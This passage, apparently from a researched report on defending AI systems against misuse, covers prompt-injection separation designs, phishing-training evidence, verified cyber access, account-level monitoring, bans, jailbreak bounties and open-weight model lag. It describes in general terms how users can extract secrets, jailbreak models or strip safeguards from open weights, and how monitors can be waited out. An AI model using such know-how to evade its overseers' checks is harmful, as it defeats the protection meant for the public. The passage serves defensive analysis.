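The method suits some tasks better than others. A rule about sending email is easy to write because the action has a clear meaning, whereas a mouse click could do almost anything depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies this as a problem for agents that operate a computer directly. Strict separation also prevents an agent from changing its plan based on what it reads. Some designs let through a limited summary of the untrusted text, but *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that these summaries often omit too much, so the agent becomes less useful or developers have to tailor the system to each task. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off and recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

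### When the user is the attacker

This separation does little to stop the publicist. CaMeL builds its plan from the user's request because it treats the user as trusted. If the publicist asks who the murderer is, the program will open the manuscript, extract the name and display it. No outsider has interfered with the plan or the data. Asking the user for confirmation won't help either, since the publicist will confirm the request.

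Least privilege can help if the secret is in a file. The publisher can deny publicists access to the manuscript, and if the assistant has only the access of the person using it, no cover story from a publicist will get it to open the file. But if the model learned the ending during training, it can reveal the ending without opening a file or using any tool. The same applies to dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. The answer itself does the harm, and rules about files and tools can't block it.

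## Identity checks, monitoring and response

When the user is the attacker, as the publicist was, a company can check who sent a message and what else that person has done, as well as the message itself. Employers face a similar problem when strangers try to deceive their staff. They usually respond with training, but the evidence that it works is weak.

### What training does for employees

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health. More than 19,500 employees were randomly assigned to five groups and received one fake phishing email a month, chosen from ten different ones. Employees who clicked the link saw an error message if they were in the control group, or training if they were in one of the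 other four, either as plain advice or as an interactive exercise.

Employees in the training groups clicked on phishing links only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference, as a fake password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients and a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had done so at least once. The compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it long before.

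An improvement this small hardly protects an organisation, because an attacker can write to every employee. Suppose 100 employees each have a 10% chance of clicking, and training cuts that to 8.3%. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is above 99.9% with or without the training.

The result was poor partly because people ignored the lesson. Depending on the type of training, they closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of sessions, and completed only 24% of sessions overall. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. The experiment covered a single organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. Still, two earlier controlled experiments elsewhere had also found no benefit from this kind of training.

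None of this shows that training a model is futile, because a model, unlike an employee, can't skip its training. But AI companies can learn more from what employers can do once they accept that somebody will be fooled.

### Controls that work after somebody is fooled

Ho and colleagues think organisations may get more for their money from technical measures, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. A password manager compares web addresses, so a convincing email doesn't affect it.

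Other controls apply the same idea to office procedure. Suppose the publisher's accounts clerk gets an email, apparently from the detective novelist, asking for royalties to go to a new bank account. The clerk can verify the request through a second channel by telephoning the novelist. The clerk must use the number already in the files, since the email may supply a false one. The call works as a check because someone who faked the email probably doesn't control the novelist's phone.

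The publisher can also require a second person to approve the change. If a good forgery fools each approver 10% of the time, and they judge it independently, it fools both 1% of the time. But if the second person approves whatever the first has approved, the rate stays at 10%.

If both approve, limited permissions still cap the loss, as with the refunds described earlier. A log of who changed what lets the publisher trace the payment and look for others like it. Reporting the fraud quickly gives the bank a chance to stop the payment. Reporting also makes an attack on many people easier to defeat, because one recipient who spots it can warn all the others. Ho's team cite earlier work in which some employees reported mass phishing quickly enough to make this defence plausible, though their own study did not measure it.

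AI companies have versions of all these controls, with differing amounts of evidence behind them.

### Verified access

A company can ask users for proof of identity. OpenAI launched a programme that does this for security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme uses know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients. By June, it had three levels of access.

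| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, open to all | Standard | Reviewing and repairing code, planning for threats |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Fewer unnecessary blocks on verified defensive work | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A specialised model, with stronger identity checks and account controls | Authorised attempts to break into systems |

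Approval is not automatic, and customers can't buy a place. In keeping with the principle of least privilege, members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI forbids them to resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 more tightly, and OpenAI did much the same with its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the model would at first go only to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

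Biologists have the same need. A filter that cannot verify users has to treat a virologist at a public laboratory like any stranger who asks about viruses.

The case for verified access rests mostly on the earlier arithmetic. OpenAI has announced how many members it expected to admit, but not how many attackers applied or got in. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how well the checks work.

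Attackers can forge or steal credentials. In that example, only one attacker in 100 could supply proof of identity, and attackers made up about 1 in 50,000 of those who did. If one attacker in ten can supply it, they make up about 1 in 5,000. That is still well below the 1 in 1,000 among everyone who asks, but each attacker who passes the check gets a more permissive model and can do more harm with it.

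Verified access also gives social engineers a reason to go back to deceiving people. An attacker who can't persuade the model may try to steal a member's password instead, and the phishing study suggests that many members would eventually click on a phishing link. To reduce the risk of theft, OpenAI has required individual members since 1 September 2026 to sign in with a passkey held in a physical device or go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey works only with the genuine site, so its owner can't type it into a fake one. It doesn't help if the member enrolled with forged papers or is a real professional who has decided to misuse the model, although in the second case the company at least knows whom it admitted.

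Checks also shut out honest people. OpenAI promised in April to use clear, objective criteria instead of deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Yet according to its help page, approval also depends on an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is harder to judge objectively than a passport. A self-taught researcher could easily do worse on that measure than a large company. The ban on serving outside customers can also exclude small businesses, which often hire specialists to handle their security. OpenAI replies that the standard model already handles common defensive work, including code review and repairs. That reduces the harm of exclusion but doesn't help an independent tester whose work requires the restricted model.

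### Reviewing an account's history

A verified user can still be an attacker, and most users never verify their identity. Companies therefore also look for patterns across an account's conversations, which can provide evidence that no single message contains, as in the example of the twelve suspects. Anthropic lists this kind of monitoring among its safeguards for Fable 5, alongside access controls, training and classifiers.

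Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. A monitor flags 30% of attackers' conversations and 1% of everyone else's, so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 30. If the monitor flags an account's only conversation, the chance that it belongs to an attacker is about 3%. If an account has had three conversations and the monitor flagged them all, the chance is

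30³ / (30³ + 999) ≈ 96%.

The calculation is valid only if each flag is independent evidence, and often it isn't. A toxicologist may trigger the same filter every day for the same innocent reason. A reviewer should look for different kinds of evidence that fit together, not just count flags.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what investigators found in one group of accounts, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT for much ordinary office work, such as translating messages between supervisors and staff or analysing accounts. But they also asked it for daily reports that estimated how much money they could eventually extract from each victim. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

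In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help in planning. The rest of the account's history revealed a much larger operation, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It also showed that the operation used other AI models, some of them running on the operation's own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor their use.

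These cases are good evidence that account review can uncover misuse that a filter on single messages would miss. They don't show how often review succeeds, because OpenAI can report only the operations it found. Criminals who describe their work to a chatbot are presumably easier to find than more careful ones. An attacker who splits a project between companies, or keeps each account's requests ordinary, gives reviewers much less to notice.

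Monitoring also reduces privacy. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. They may have good reasons. A security firm's conversations, for example, can describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, and stored copies would be valuable to a thief. But without these records, the provider can't review a customer's past conversations. OpenAI warns that its more permissive security models may come with limits on zero data retention, and that the problem is greatest when customers reach the models through another company's platform, which hides who they are and what they want.

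A provider can make monitoring less intrusive by having software do the first review, letting only a few employees read what it flags, and deleting the rest after a fixed time. These limits make monitoring easier to accept, but a patient attacker can wait until earlier requests have been deleted and can no longer be considered alongside later ones.

### Bans that come too late

Once investigators are confident, companies usually close the accounts. OpenAI thinks the group behind the dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, so many victims had presumably lost money before the ban. One company also acted late in GAO's covert tests, suspending GAO's investigators only after they had finished.

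Even a late ban can prevent an attacker's next crime, and banning the attacker early also limits the number of attempts. In the earlier example of an attack with a 2% chance of success per try, stopping the attacker after ten tries instead of 100 cuts the chance of at least one success from 87% to about 18%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts can still make all 100 attempts. Bans are therefore much more effective when each new account requires a new identity, which is another reason to verify users' identities.

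Closing an account partway through a fraud operation prevents further harm, because the harm from fraud builds up over weeks. It helps much less against someone who needs a single answer to carry out an attack, because that person still has the answer after the account is closed. The most dangerous requests therefore still need safeguards that act before the user sees any of the answer.

OpenAI publishes threat reports partly so that its bans also help other companies. If banned scammers move to another chatbot, its developer may recognise their methods from the reports. The reports also describe the websites and social media accounts that scammers use, which other companies can close. OpenAI observes that advertising and popular accounts did more to spread such material than AI-written text alone, so those companies may sometimes be better placed to stop the harm.

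### From a reported jailbreak to a repair

AI companies want to hear about jailbreaks before criminals use them, just as employers want staff to report suspicious emails quickly. A bounty programme pays people who find a jailbreak and report it privately. The company then reproduces the technique, judges how serious it is, and changes the safeguards. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations.

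The evidence for bounties is better than for most of the other measures. Paid attackers exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's first classifiers, and the later designs had fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt. But bounties only reach people who want to take part, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak may prefer to sell it, use it or keep it for prestige, like the jailbreaker who announced one in July 2026 and withheld the details.

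Reports are also of little use if they sit unread over a weekend. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The draft severity scale is meant to help staff decide which reports can wait.

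A fast response limits how much an attacker can gain from each jailbreak. In the earlier example, an attacker who spent $20,000 on finding a jailbreak and cleared $950 on each task needed 22 tasks to make a profit, which would take until the fifth day at five tasks a day. If the company blocks the technique after two days, the attacker has completed ten tasks and lost $10,500. This assumes the company learns of the jailbreak at once, which is the hardest part if the attacker keeps quiet. Anthropic's announcement describes a plan, so it isn't evidence of how fast the team responds in practice.

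Government testers are an outside check on the developer, somewhat like the second signature on a payment. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each repair. It also agreed to show the agencies its threat reports before publication.

British and American government testers have found universal jailbreaks that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. Government testers can also combine findings from several companies, which no single developer can do. However, this testing remains voluntary, and Anthropic wants regulation that applies the same rules to every leading developer. Companies may hesitate to share bad news with an agency that can take their product off the market, as happened to Fable 5.

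### When anyone can download the weights

All these measures depend on the company that runs the model. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights and run them on their own computers. They need no account, so there is no identity to check, no history to review and nothing to ban. The developer can fix a reported jailbreak in the next version, but can't change the copies people already have. Users don't need a jailbreak if they can remove the safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives this as a drawback of such models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still check its own customers, but customers who object can run the model elsewhere.

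How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

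The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so its length depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The estimated lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is longer for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October estimate of six to seven months by the research group Epoch AI. At that time, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models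 on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

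Who may use the most capable closed models still matters if defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up. In that case, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in concluding from open-weight progress that there is little sense in arguing over such access. OpenAI expected capable open-weight models when it launched its programme, and gave that as a reason to let defenders use its best models first. If defenders find and repair a flaw in March, attackers can't use it in September against anyone who has installed the repair.

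Publishing a security fix can show attackers where to look. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. A head start for defenders is probably even less useful in biology, where no software update can protect people from a pathogen. For open-weight models, developers have to rely on what they do before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to publish the weights.
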